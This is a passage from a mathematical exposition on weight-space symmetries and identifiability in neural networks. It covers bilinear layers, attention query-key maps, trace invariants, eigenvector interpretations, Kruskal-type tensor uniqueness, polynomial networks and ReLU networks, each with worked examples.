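At (3, 1), the left side is 9 + 1 and the right side is 8 + 2. The first layer has incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both Gram matrices are the identity, so the layers are in one orbit under rotations and reflections. Under reordering and rescaling they are in two orbits, because their neuron tensors differ:

| Layer | Tensor of neuron 1 | Tensor of neuron 2 | Sum |
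|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (0, 0), (0, 1) | identity |
| ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² | rows (½, ½), (½, ½) | rows (½, −½), (−½, ½) | identity |

Whether the two layers count as equivalent thus depends on the group, even though no output can tell them apart.

Separation by inner products, a version of the first fundamental theorem of invariant theory, also applies to data. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that if a network's initial weights have no preferred direction, the distribution of its first-layer activations depends on the training inputs only through their inner products.

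The signs of the outgoing weights determine which changes to the hidden values preserve the output. With outgoing weights 1 and −1, the layer computes x₁² − x₂². A general rotation changes this output, but replacing the hidden values x₁ and x₂ with 1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ and 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ does not. At (3, 1), the new hidden values are 4.5 and 3.5, and 20.25 − 12.25 is 8, as before. The coefficients of such changes can be arbitrarily large, so the group they form is not compact and separation can fail. For example, a layer with one input, incoming weights 1 and 1, and outgoing weights 1 and −1 computes x² − x² = 0. Setting both incoming weights to zero gives the same output, but no invertible linear map turns nonzero weights into zero.

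### Invertible maps in attention heads

An attention head contains a similar sum of products, but with two different inputs. If x is the vector at the position that looks for information and y the vector at a position that it may draw on, the head computes a query Ax, a key By and the score

(Ax)·(By) = xᵀAᵀBy.

Any invertible matrix g maps the pair (A, B) to (gA, g⁻ᵀB), where g⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of g. The two changes cancel in the product AᵀB, so every score stays the same.

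For example, let A be the identity and let B have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the query Ax is (1, 2), the key By is (7, 1) and the score is 7 + 2 = 9. Now let g have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the query by g gives (3, 2), multiplying the key by the inverse transpose of g gives (7, −6), and the score is still 21 − 12 = 9. Because the coordinates can change without changing the score, a large value in one coordinate of a query or key has no meaning by itself.

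If A and B have full row rank, meaning that their rows are linearly independent, the product AᵀB determines the orbit. Suppose AᵀB = A′ᵀB′, where all four matrices have k rows and rank k. Then B has a right inverse B⁺, with BB⁺ equal to the identity. Multiplying both sides on the right by B⁺ gives Aᵀ = A′ᵀB′B⁺, or A = hA′ with h = (B′B⁺)ᵀ. Since A has rank k, h is invertible. Substituting for A in AᵀB = A′ᵀB′ gives A′ᵀhᵀB = A′ᵀB′, and since the columns of A′ᵀ are linearly independent, B′ = hᵀB. Setting g = h⁻¹ gives A′ = gA and B′ = g⁻ᵀB.

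Without full rank, the product can miss a difference:

| | A | B | AᵀB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| Head 2 | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) |

An invertible map never changes the rank of B, which is 1 in head 1 and 2 in head 2, so the heads are in different orbits. Head 2 computes a second key coordinate that no query uses. Multiplying that coordinate by smaller and smaller factors brings head 2 as close as we like to head 1 without leaving its orbit, so no continuous invariant can separate the two. We can tell whether this problem can arise from the rank of the product, which is k exactly when both A and B have full row rank.

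The value and output matrices of a head have the same freedom. The value matrix extracts a vector from each position, the output matrix writes it back into the residual stream, and only their product matters. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem for whole layers of heads without positional encoding. If every matrix has full rank and no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product, then two layers compute the same function only if reordering the heads and applying invertible maps within them turns one layer into the other. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) concludes that the two products of each head characterise the layer in practice. In a model with 768 dimensions and 12 heads, each head typically has an internal space of 64 dimensions and 196,608 weights. The two invertible maps make 2·64² = 8,192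 dimensions of each head's weight space redundant.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list a smaller group for queries and keys, in which the same rotation or reflection acts on both. They argue that a general invertible map would change the score unless something compensated for it, but applying g⁻ᵀ to the keys does compensate for applying g to the queries. The choice of group affects which invariants are enough. François and Ravera use the query-key product as their invariant, but two settings can have the same product without being related by a shared rotation or reflection. In the numerical example, A starts as the identity and gA has a row of length √2, so no rotation or reflection connects the two settings even though their products agree. Telling such settings apart also requires the Gram matrices AᵀA and BᵀB.

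Many current language models remove most of this freedom through rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The score then uses AᵀRB, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. Tran and colleagues show that the only invertible maps that still cancel for every distance are those that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the query-key freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. Older sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed vector to each input, do not reduce this freedom.

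In the numerical example, suppose R is a quarter turn at some distance. The original pair gives AᵀRB with rows (0, −1) and (2, 1), and the transformed pair gives rows (2, 0) and (4, 1). The heads agree at distance zero but not at this distance, so an invariant for rotary attention has to include the products for several distances. But a pair of query coordinates now has a meaning of its own, because it corresponds to one speed of rotation.

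Under gradient flow, each scale factor of a neuron gave a conserved quantity, but invertible maps can have fewer conserved quantities than independent directions of symmetry. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, work through a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, which has four such directions but only three conserved quantities. In the notation used here, these quantities are the distinct entries of the symmetric matrix AAᵀ − BBᵀ. The shared rotation of A and B has no conserved quantity, because such a quantity would have to keep rising as we rotate, but a full turn leads back to the starting weights.

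Requiring balanced weights, AAᵀ = BBᵀ, removes the stretching but still allows any shared rotation, so it doesn't give a normal form by itself. We can remove most of this remaining freedom with the singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and the columns of U and V are orthonormal. If AᵀB has rank k, we can keep its k nonzero singular values and choose A = Σ^½Uᵀ and B = Σ^½Vᵀ. This pair is balanced and, if the singular values are all different, unique up to signs once we fix their order.

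### Rotating the input space

Two networks can compute the same function but store their internal vectors in different bases. If a layer in the second network receives Ux where the first receives x, its weights must undo the rotation U. François and Ravera separate this change of basis from the redundancy inside a head. Rotating the input to a single layer without changing its weights usually changes its output, so the change of basis is a symmetry only when the neighbouring parts of the network change as well, as with the residual stream.

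Suppose first that the outputs have a fixed meaning, such as the classes of an image classifier. Output a of a bilinear layer is then a quadratic function xᵀM_ax. Its interaction matrix M_a says how strongly each pair of inputs contributes to the output. As before, only the symmetric part matters, so we take M_a to be symmetric. In the new basis, every interaction matrix changes by the same rule,

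M_a → UM_aUᵀ,

with the same U for all outputs. This is simultaneous conjugation.

For one output, the eigenvalues separate the orbits. A symmetric matrix has an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors, so two such matrices with the same eigenvalues differ only by a rotation or reflection that carries one basis to the other. With several outputs, the eigenvalues of each matrix are no longer enough:

| Interaction matrices A, B | Outputs | Eigenvalues of A | Eigenvalues of B | tr(AB) |
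|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0), diag(1, 0) | x₁², x₁² | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0), diag(0, 1) | x₁², x₂² | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Here diag(1, 0) is the matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first layer's two outputs are always equal, and no change of input basis can make them differ. The eigenvalues don't reflect this because they stay the same even if we rotate each output's matrix separately, while simultaneous conjugation applies the same rotation to both matrices.

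The trace of a product, tr(AB), is the sum of its diagonal entries. It is invariant because UAUᵀUBUᵀ = UABUᵀ, and a change of basis doesn't affect a trace. If A has eigenvalues λ_i with eigenvectors v_i, and B has eigenvalues μ_j with eigenvectors w_j, then

tr(AB) = ∑ᵢⱼ λ_i μ_j (v_i·w_j)².

The trace therefore depends on the angles between the eigenvectors of different outputs. If A and B each detect a single direction with eigenvalue 1, the trace is the squared cosine of the angle between those directions, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees. Varying this angle gives infinitely many orbits between the two in the table, all with the same eigenvalues.

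Comparing outputs in pairs is still not enough. Consider two layers with three inputs and three outputs:

- the first has outputs ½(x₁ + x₂)², ½(x₂ + x₃)² and ½(x₃ + x₁)²;
- the second has outputs ½(x₁ − x₂)², ½(x₂ − x₃)² and ½(x₃ − x₁)².

Each output detects one direction, and any two directions in the same layer have an inner product of ½ in the first layer and −½ in the second. The trace of the product of any two interaction matrices is ¼ in both layers. But the trace of the product of all three is the product of the three inner products, which is 1/8 for the first layer and −1/8 for the second. The layers do behave differently, since the second outputs only zeros whenever all three inputs are equal, while every nonzero input to the first layer gives at least one nonzero output.

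The traces of all products of the interaction matrices, of any length and with repeated factors allowed, separate the orbits. *Orthogonal matrix invariants* (Lopatin, 2010) states that the traces of products of the matrices and their transposes generate all polynomial invariants of simultaneous conjugation by rotations and reflections. These invariants separate all orbits because the group is compact. Interaction matrices are symmetric, so including their transposes adds no new products.

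Jing gives another proof. Equal traces imply that some invertible matrix P satisfies A_iP = PB_i for every i. Transposing this gives PᵀA_i = B_iPᵀ, and combining the two equations gives PPᵀA_i = A_iPPᵀ. So (PPᵀ)^(−½)P, which is a rotation or reflection, also turns each A_i into B_i.

The argument depends on the symmetry of the matrices. A linear map M from the hidden space to itself, as in a recurrent network without activations, becomes gMg⁻¹ under an invertible change of basis g. Elmer (2025) explains in *The Separating Variety for Matrix Invariants* that traces generate the invariants here too, but that not all orbits are closed. In Jing's example, every power of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has the same trace as the identity, but no change of basis turns one matrix into the other. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, traces of products with the transpose are also invariant,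 and tr(MMᵀ) distinguishes the two matrices because it is 3 for the first and 2 for the identity.

The list of traces is finite but far too long to use. Futorny, Horn and Sergeichuk (2017), in *Specht's criterion for systems of linear mappings*, collect bounds on the number of factors needed to compare two matrices. For products of a 100 × 100 matrix and its transpose, one bound is 10,000 factors and a better one is about 1,470. The number of possible products roughly doubles with each additional factor.

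A normal form is more practical for generic layers. If the first interaction matrix has no repeated eigenvalues, we can rotate the input space so that this matrix is diagonal with its entries in decreasing order. After that, we can only flip the signs of axes while keeping this form. With two inputs, the second matrix then has rows (p, q) and (q, r), and p, r and q² determine the orbit. The method becomes unreliable when two eigenvalues of the first matrix are nearly equal.

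### Eigenvectors of trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues use these interaction matrices to interpret trained networks without running them on data. They choose an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5, and add up the layer's interaction matrices with the weights given by that direction. They then make the result symmetric and compute its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, so that the output becomes

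∑ᵢ λ_i (v_i·x)².

Each term works like a hidden neuron that squares its weighted sum. Keeping the terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation of the matrix for a given number of terms.

In networks that classify handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors look like strokes of the digit or the whole digit. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on network size. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

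Pearce and colleagues also studied a small language model trained on children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal vectors into a small number of active features, to find meaningful input and output directions. One output feature becomes active on negation words such as "not" and "never" when the input also contains features that favour negative words, and it raises the probability of positive words instead. Its interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The terms for these two eigenvalues alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature is active.

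The two eigenvalues of opposite sign are what one would expect from a product. If s measures negative sentiment and n measures negation, then

s·n = ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)².

The squares cancel when only one of the two is present, and the first square is larger when both are. One bilinear neuron can compute this product directly, so the two eigenvectors do not show that the network uses two neurons. The eigenvectors describe the function of the output and would be the same for any weights in the fibre.

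They do depend on the basis of the input space. The following table applies to a fixed output direction, or to two of them where it mentions two outputs:

| Quantity | Reordering, rescaling or exchange in the hidden layer | Rotation of the input space | General invertible map of the input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction matrix | unchanged | M → UMUᵀ | changes |
| Eigenvalues | unchanged | unchanged | only the numbers of positive, negative and zero ones stay |
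| Eigenvectors | unchanged | v → Uv | change |
| Angles between eigenvectors of two outputs | unchanged | unchanged | change |
| Traces of products | unchanged | unchanged | change |

Cosine similarity between eigenvectors of two networks is meaningful only if the eigenvectors are in the same basis. For image models, the pixels provide this basis. Inside a language model, two training runs may use rotated versions of the same features, so we have to align them before comparing eigenvectors.

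The last column matters for the image models, in which a linear embedding comes before the bilinear layer. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and the embedding leaves the inputs as they are. The eigenvectors then split the output into ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If we double the first coordinate in the embedding and halve the weights that multiply it, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvectors of the new interaction matrix give ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)². The first pattern, projected back onto the pixels, changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Computing the interaction matrix in pixel coordinates before taking eigenvectors avoids the problem. The problem doesn't arise in a transformer whose normalisation allows only rotations.

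Repeated eigenvalues cause a different ambiguity. The interaction matrix of x₁² + x₂² is the identity, so every orthonormal basis consists of eigenvectors, and the method cannot distinguish the two layers compared earlier. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. The eigenvectors of diag(1.001, 0.999) lie along the coordinate axes, while those of the matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) are at 45 degrees to them.

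Pearce and colleagues also note that the eigenvectors of one output are orthogonal to each other, while those of different outputs can overlap. This constraint may hide features that aren't orthogonal. They expect this to matter most for outputs with many large eigenvalues. tr(AB) captures the overlaps between outputs, but separate lists of eigenvalues leave them out.

If no output direction has a known meaning, Pearce and colleagues flatten each interaction matrix into a row, stack the rows and take the singular value decomposition. In a digit classifier, the most important output direction found this way roughly separates digits with a prominent vertical line from those with a horizontal one. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the outputs' Gram matrix, whose entries are the traces tr(M_aM_b). These eigenvalues stay the same even if the output space rotates too. They are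 2 and 0 for the outputs x₁², x₁² and 1 and 1 for x₁², x₂², so they tell those two layers apart. But they depend only on pairs of outputs, so they are the same for the two layers with three outputs, only one of which ignores an input direction.

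## When the function fixes the weights up to symmetry

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer's outputs are the same for all weights in a fibre, so they can't distinguish orbits within the same fibre. If each fibre is a single orbit, two networks of the same shape with the same function differ only by symmetries, and the function determines the value of every invariant. Whether a fibre is a single orbit depends on the type of layer, the number of neurons and sometimes the individual weights.

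### Power sums of neuron tensors

For bilinear layers without dead neurons, the unordered list of neuron tensors separates the orbits under reordering and rescaling. As with whole neurons earlier, power sums can replace the list. Let T_h be the neuron tensor of neuron h, or its symmetric part if both sides of the layer receive the same input. For a layer with n neurons, the sums

P_k = ∑_h T_h ⊗ T_h ⊗ … ⊗ T_h (k factors), with k from 1 to n,

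together separate the orbits.

P₁ is the layer tensor or its symmetric part, so it contains the same information as the function. The higher power sums can distinguish layers that compute the same function. Neuron splitting is the easiest way to produce such layers. It replaces a neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights and share the original outgoing weights between them. With one input and one output, each neuron tensor is a single number, and a neuron that computes 6x² can split in many ways:

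| Neuron tensors | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 26 |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 |

A layer with more neurons than necessary to compute its function always has this freedom. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) uses the same step in reverse. If only one orbit of n-neuron layers computes a function, no smaller layer can compute it, because splitting neurons in the smaller layer would give n-neuron layers in more than one orbit.

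Layers without split neurons can also have different power sums. For example, the layer that computes x₁² + x₂² and the same layer rotated by 45 degrees have the same P₁, but the squares of the top-left entries of their neuron tensors sum to 1 in the first layer and ½ in the second.

### Layers with two separate inputs

If a bilinear layer multiplies weighted sums of two unrelated inputs, x and y, as a layer for matrix multiplication does, its function determines the whole layer tensor. Writing this tensor as a sum of neuron tensors is a CP decomposition. The fibre is a single orbit exactly when the decomposition into n terms is unique up to the order of the terms.

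With one output, the layer tensor is a matrix, and any invertible map of the hidden space gives another factorisation, as in an attention head. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) contrasts matrices with tensors of three or more indices, whose decompositions are unique under mild conditions. In the simplest case, these conditions are that the vectors l_h are linearly independent, the vectors r_h are too, and no two output columns d_h are proportional.

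To see why this is enough, choose an output direction f and add up the interaction matrices of the outputs with weights given by f:

M_f = ∑_h (f·d_h) l_h r_hᵀ.

The rank of M_f is the number of neurons with f·d_h ≠ 0. It is n for most directions f and drops exactly when f is orthogonal to some d_h. The function determines M_f and therefore where its rank drops, which gives the line through each d_h. Any other n-neuron layer with the same function must also reach rank n, so its incoming weight vectors are independent too, and its output columns lie on the same lines.

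If f is orthogonal to d_h alone, the rows of M_f span the same space as the r vectors of all the other neurons. There is one such space for each neuron, and intersecting the spaces for every neuron except h gives the line through r_h. The columns of M_f give the line through each l_h in the same way. Since the products l_h r_hᵀ are linearly independent, only one choice of scale for each neuron tensor fits the function.

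We can carry this out by hand for a layer with the outputs

x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ and x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

Here M_f has rows (f₁, 0) and (2f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₂). Its determinant is f₁(f₁ + f₂), so the output columns are proportional to (1, 0) and (1, 1). At f = (1, −1), the second neuron drops out and both rows of M_f are (1, 0), so the first neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)y₁. At f = (0, 1), the first neuron drops out, so the second computes x₂(y₁ + y₂). Any other two-neuron layer that computes these outputs differs only in the order and scaling of its neurons.

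Kruskal's theorem covers layers with more neurons. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. For (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) it is 2, but for (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1, because two of the vectors are proportional. If k_d, k_l and k_r are the Kruskal ranks of the output columns and the two lists of incoming weight vectors, the decomposition is unique whenever

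2n ≤ k_d + k_l + k_r − 2.

Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) prove this in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* by studying the directions f for which M_f has low rank, as in the simple case above.

With ten outputs and ten coordinates in each input, generic vectors have Kruskal rank 10, so the theorem covers up to 14 neurons. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Borsoi and colleagues cite a newer result that guarantees uniqueness for generic weights with up to 34 neurons at these dimensions. But uniqueness always fails when two output columns are proportional. If two neurons have the same d, their incoming weights enter the function only through l₁r₁ᵀ + l₂r₂ᵀ, which also equals (l₁ + l₂)r₁ᵀ + l₂(r₂ − r₁)ᵀ.

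Even when a layer's exact decomposition is unique, a smaller layer may compute almost the same function. Computing the outputs x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ and x₁y₁ exactly takes three neurons. With two, the determinant of M_f would be a multiple of (f·d₁)(f·d₂). Since the determinant is −f₁², both output columns would have to be proportional to (1, 0), and the second output would always be zero. But two neurons can approximate both outputs as closely as we like. One computes (x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂) with outgoing weights 1/ε and 1, and the other computes x₁y₁ with outgoing weights −1/ε and 0. For ε = 0.001 and x = y = (1, 1), they output 2.001 and about 1.002 instead of 2 and 1.

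Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that this cannot happen under Kruskal's condition, even if we weaken it by one. Layers with fewer neurons then cannot approximate the function arbitrarily well, however large their weights.

### Layers that receive the same input twice

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that if y = x, the function determines only the symmetric part of the layer tensor. For example, the outputs of two neurons that compute x₁y₂ and −x₂y₁ can have a nonzero sum when x and y differ, but they cancel when y = x.

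When y = x, the layer we just recovered can no longer be recovered from its function. Its outputs are (x₁ + x₂)² and x₂(x₁ + x₂). The original neurons compute x₁(x₁ + x₂) and x₂(x₁ + x₂), with output columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Another layer produces the same outputs by computing (x₁ + x₂)² in one neuron and x₂(x₁ + x₂) in the other, with output columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reordering, rescaling and exchange cannot turn one layer into the other, because none of them turns (1, 1) into a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1).

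The visible part of a neuron is d_h ⊗ S_h, where S_h = ½(l_h r_hᵀ + r_h l_hᵀ) has rank two unless l_h and r_h are proportional, so Kruskal's theorem for plain CP decompositions doesn't settle this case. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) covers sums of terms that each combine a vector with a low-rank matrix. It includes a known theorem that guarantees a unique decomposition if no two output columns are proportional and the l and r vectors of all neurons together are linearly independent. Each S_h then determines l_h and r_h up to order and scale, as we saw for single neurons, so the fibre is one orbit.

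This theorem requires at least twice as many inputs as neurons, while the hidden layers of transformers usually have more neurons than inputs. If the output columns are linearly independent, a Kruskal-type version requires only that any n/2 + 1 neurons (rounded up) have linearly independent l and r vectors. For 20 neurons, this lowers the minimum number of inputs from 40 to 22.

Domanov and De Lathauwer also prove uniqueness for generic terms in larger sums. For 10 × 10 matrices of rank two and at least 64 outputs, their theorem allows 64 terms. But layers with the same input on both sides have symmetric matrices, which have measure zero among all matrices, so the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for them. With 64 terms, uniqueness fails. Symmetric 10 × 10 matrices form a 55-dimensional space, so any 64 of them satisfy a relation ∑_h c_h S_h = 0 in which the coefficients c_h are not all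 zero. Adding c_h·v to each output column d_h, for any vector v, then leaves the function unchanged.

### Power activations

The problem is simpler if l = r, because the neuron then squares one weighted sum and S_h has rank one. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks whose activation raises each weighted sum to a fixed power p. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights w by c and dividing its outgoing weights d by cᵖ leaves the function unchanged. They call an architecture globally identifiable if the function of a generic network with that architecture determines its weights up to reordering neurons and rescaling them in this way.

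For d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons and d₂ outputs, with d₀ and d₁ at least 2, they prove global identifiability if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) states a version of Kruskal's theorem for tensors with any number of indices, and the bound follows from it. For a sum of n rank-one tensors, the theorem requires 2n to be at most 1 plus the sum of all the Kruskal ranks, each reduced by 1. Each neuron contributes one such tensor, d ⊗ w ⊗ … ⊗ w with r copies of w, so n = d₁. If the outgoing weights have Kruskal rank k₂ and the incoming ones k₁, the condition becomes 2d₁ ≤ k₂ + r(k₁ − 1). A generic matrix has the largest Kruskal rank its size allows, which gives the two minima in the formula.

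For widths (3, 2, 2), the bound is (4 − 2)/1 = 2, so squares are enough. For widths (3, 2, 1), it is (4 − 1)/1 = 3, so the bound requires cubes. Squares fail with one output because rotating (x₁, x₂) leaves x₁² + x₂² unchanged. A second output x₁² − x₂² removes this freedom, because the squares of the rotated coordinates cannot produce it. Cubes remove it even with one output.

Counting dimensions gives the same answer for a network with squared activations and one output. The network has 8 weights, and rescaling makes 2 of them redundant, which leaves 6. The functions it can compute are the quadratic forms in three variables of rank at most two, which form a set of dimension 5. The one remaining dimension corresponds to the rotation.

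However, counting weights can give the wrong dimension for the set of functions a network computes. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists the cases with one output where this happens. In one of them, a network with three inputs, five neurons and fourth powers has 15 free weights after rescaling, as many as a homogeneous polynomial of degree four in three variables has coefficients. Yet the functions it computes form a set of dimension less than 15, so a generic fibre contains infinitely many orbits.

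The bound is not tight for wide layers. For a layer with squared activations, ten inputs and at least as many outputs as neurons, it allows up to 18 neurons. Usevich and colleagues cite stronger results that allow up to 45. Identifiability is impossible above 55, the number of coefficients in a quadratic form with ten variables, because the neurons' squares are then linearly dependent.

When the power r is at least 2d₁ − 1, there is an exact criterion for individual two-layer networks, not just for generic ones. The function determines the weights up to symmetry if and only if no two neurons have proportional incoming weights and no neuron has all-zero outgoing weights.

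A generic polynomial activation, such as one that mixes several powers, doesn't even allow rescaling. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that neurons with different nonzero incoming weights have linearly independent outputs if the activation's degree is high enough for the width. If two such networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, their difference is a weighted sum of neuron outputs that is always zero, so each incoming weight vector must have the same total outgoing weight in both networks. If neither network has duplicated or dead neurons, the two differ only in the order of their neurons.

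### Deep polynomial networks

Deep networks are harder, and the main result of Usevich and colleagues guarantees only that an architecture is finitely identifiable, meaning that a generic fibre contains finitely many orbits. They prove that a deep network with power activations is finitely identifiable if each block of two consecutive layers is. When checking a block, we replace its number of inputs with the smallest width up to that point.

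For a network with layer widths (10, 4, 8, 8, 3), the blocks to check are (10, 4, 8), (4, 8, 8) and (4, 8, 3), and the bound gives activation powers of 2, 3 and 5 respectively. The last block actually has eight inputs, but it is checked with four. With eight, it would need only a power of 2. If no layer is wider than the one before it and every width is at least two, a power of 2 is enough in every layer. If the network has a single output, the last activation needs a power of at least 3.

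The proof proceeds one layer at a time. Finite identifiability means that at generic weights, every small change other than rescaling changes the function to first order. Let q be the vector of weighted sums that enter the last activation. By induction, small changes in the earlier weights change q, except for rescalings. It remains to show that changes in q or in the last layer's weights change the output. This depends on the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which reaches its maximum at generic weights if it does so anywhere. Usevich and colleagues therefore need only one example where the rank is at its maximum, and they build a q simple enough to reduce the problem to a two-layer network.

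Finitely many orbits can still be more than one. Usevich and colleagues give the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², which a network with two hidden layers of squares can compute in two ways:

| Step | First network, at (2, 1) | Second network, at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First squares | x₁², x₂²: 4, 1 | (x₁ + x₂)², (x₁ − x₂)²: 9, 1 |
| Weighted sums | x₁² + x₂², x₁² − x₂²: 5, 3 | x₁² + x₂², 2x₁x₂: 5, 4 |
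| Second squares | 25, 9 | 25, 16 |
| Outputs | 25, 9 | 25, 25 − 16 = 9 |

In both networks, the function of each two-layer block determines the block's weights up to symmetry. But the networks are in different orbits, and their hidden neurons compute different intermediate quantities.

Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such coincidences occur only for special weights, which would make a generic fibre a single orbit under the conditions of their theorem. Massarenti and Mella prove this for networks with at least two outputs if the power in each hidden layer is at least one less than twice the layer's width, and all widths before the output are at least two. A layer with 1,000 neurons would need a power of at least 1,999, so these conditions are far from those of networks used in practice. Kohn and colleagues settle the question for deep networks with generic polynomial activations when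 the degrees grow sufficiently from layer to layer. Without that assumption, their result depends on an unproved conjecture about linear independence.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network's function has kinks where neurons switch on or off. For one hidden layer with generic weights, these kinks determine the network up to reordering and positive rescaling of its neurons. For deep networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the function on a suitable set of inputs to determine all the weights. They prove this by identifying the layers one at a time.

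In deep networks, however, a later layer can hide a kink. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers and show that this produces additional symmetries. A small example is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The first inner neuron switches on at x₁ = 0, but the outer neuron stays off until x₁ is greater than 1. The function has no kink along the line x₁ = 0, which Gegenfurtner and colleagues call a hidden hyperplane. We can move this line by changing two biases:

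ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t)

is the same function for every t ≥ −1. No reordering or rescaling produces this change, and the function cannot tell us where the first neuron switches on.

The same network also has a discrete symmetry:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

At (3, 1), both networks give 1, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 2 − 0 − 1. At (3, −1), both give 2, since 3 − 0 − 1 = 4 − 1 − 1. They also agree on every other input. An analyst would say the first neuron responds to x₁ in one network and to x₁ − x₂ in the other. This flip requires a second hidden layer with a single neuron, while the shift can also occur in wider layers.

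Neurons that never switch off also let us change the weights without changing the function. The second hidden layer receives only numbers that are zero or positive, so a neuron with positive weights and a positive bias outputs its weighted sum plus its bias. Several such neurons act like a linear layer, so we can replace them with certain mixtures of themselves and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. We can also flip the signs of another neuron's incoming weights and bias if the always-on neurons can supply the extra z in ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), which is sometimes possible.

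If the first hidden layer has at least two neurons but no more neurons than there are inputs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that these are all the extra symmetries for generic weights. They call this shape a bottleneck. Whether the function determines the weights then depends only on the signs in the second hidden layer. It fails exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead;
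- some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases are negative.

They use this to bound how often identifiability holds for weights drawn uniformly from a ball. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, it holds for between 99.0% and 99.5% of weights. With ten in the first and 1,000 in the second, it holds for at most 61%, because some neuron is then likely to have all its signs equal. Training does not draw weights this way, so the percentages for trained networks may be quite different.

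The description of the fibres also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function. The hard cases built from graphs don't contradict this, because they have many equal weights and so are not generic. For wider first layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow exponentially.

Unlike with power activations, checking consecutive layers is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that in some ReLU networks, each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. Their sign conditions let us build an example. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the first hidden layer, and let the next two layers compute

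b₁ = ReLU(2a₁ − a₂ + 2), b₂ = ReLU(−a₁ + 2a₂ + 2), c = ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1).

The signs meet none of the three conditions, so for generic weights close to these, each pair of hidden layers followed by a linear output is identifiable. But in the full network, a₁ and a₂ are ReLU outputs and are never negative. This means b₁ + b₂ is at least a₁ + a₂ + 4, so c is always on. If a₁ and a₂ could be negative, c would sometimes switch off, for example at a₁ = a₂ = −2. Because c is always on, we can raise its bias slightly and lower the output bias to compensate, without changing the function. This freedom remains after small changes to the weights, so unlike the freedom in the polynomial example, it doesn't depend on special values.

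Even where the exact function determines the weights, a close approximation may not. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result about networks with the usual activations and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. The functions of such networks can get ever closer to zero while every choice of weights that computes them grows without limit. Two networks can therefore have nearly equal outputs and very different weights, even after allowing for all symmetries.

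### Symmetries that hold only on some data

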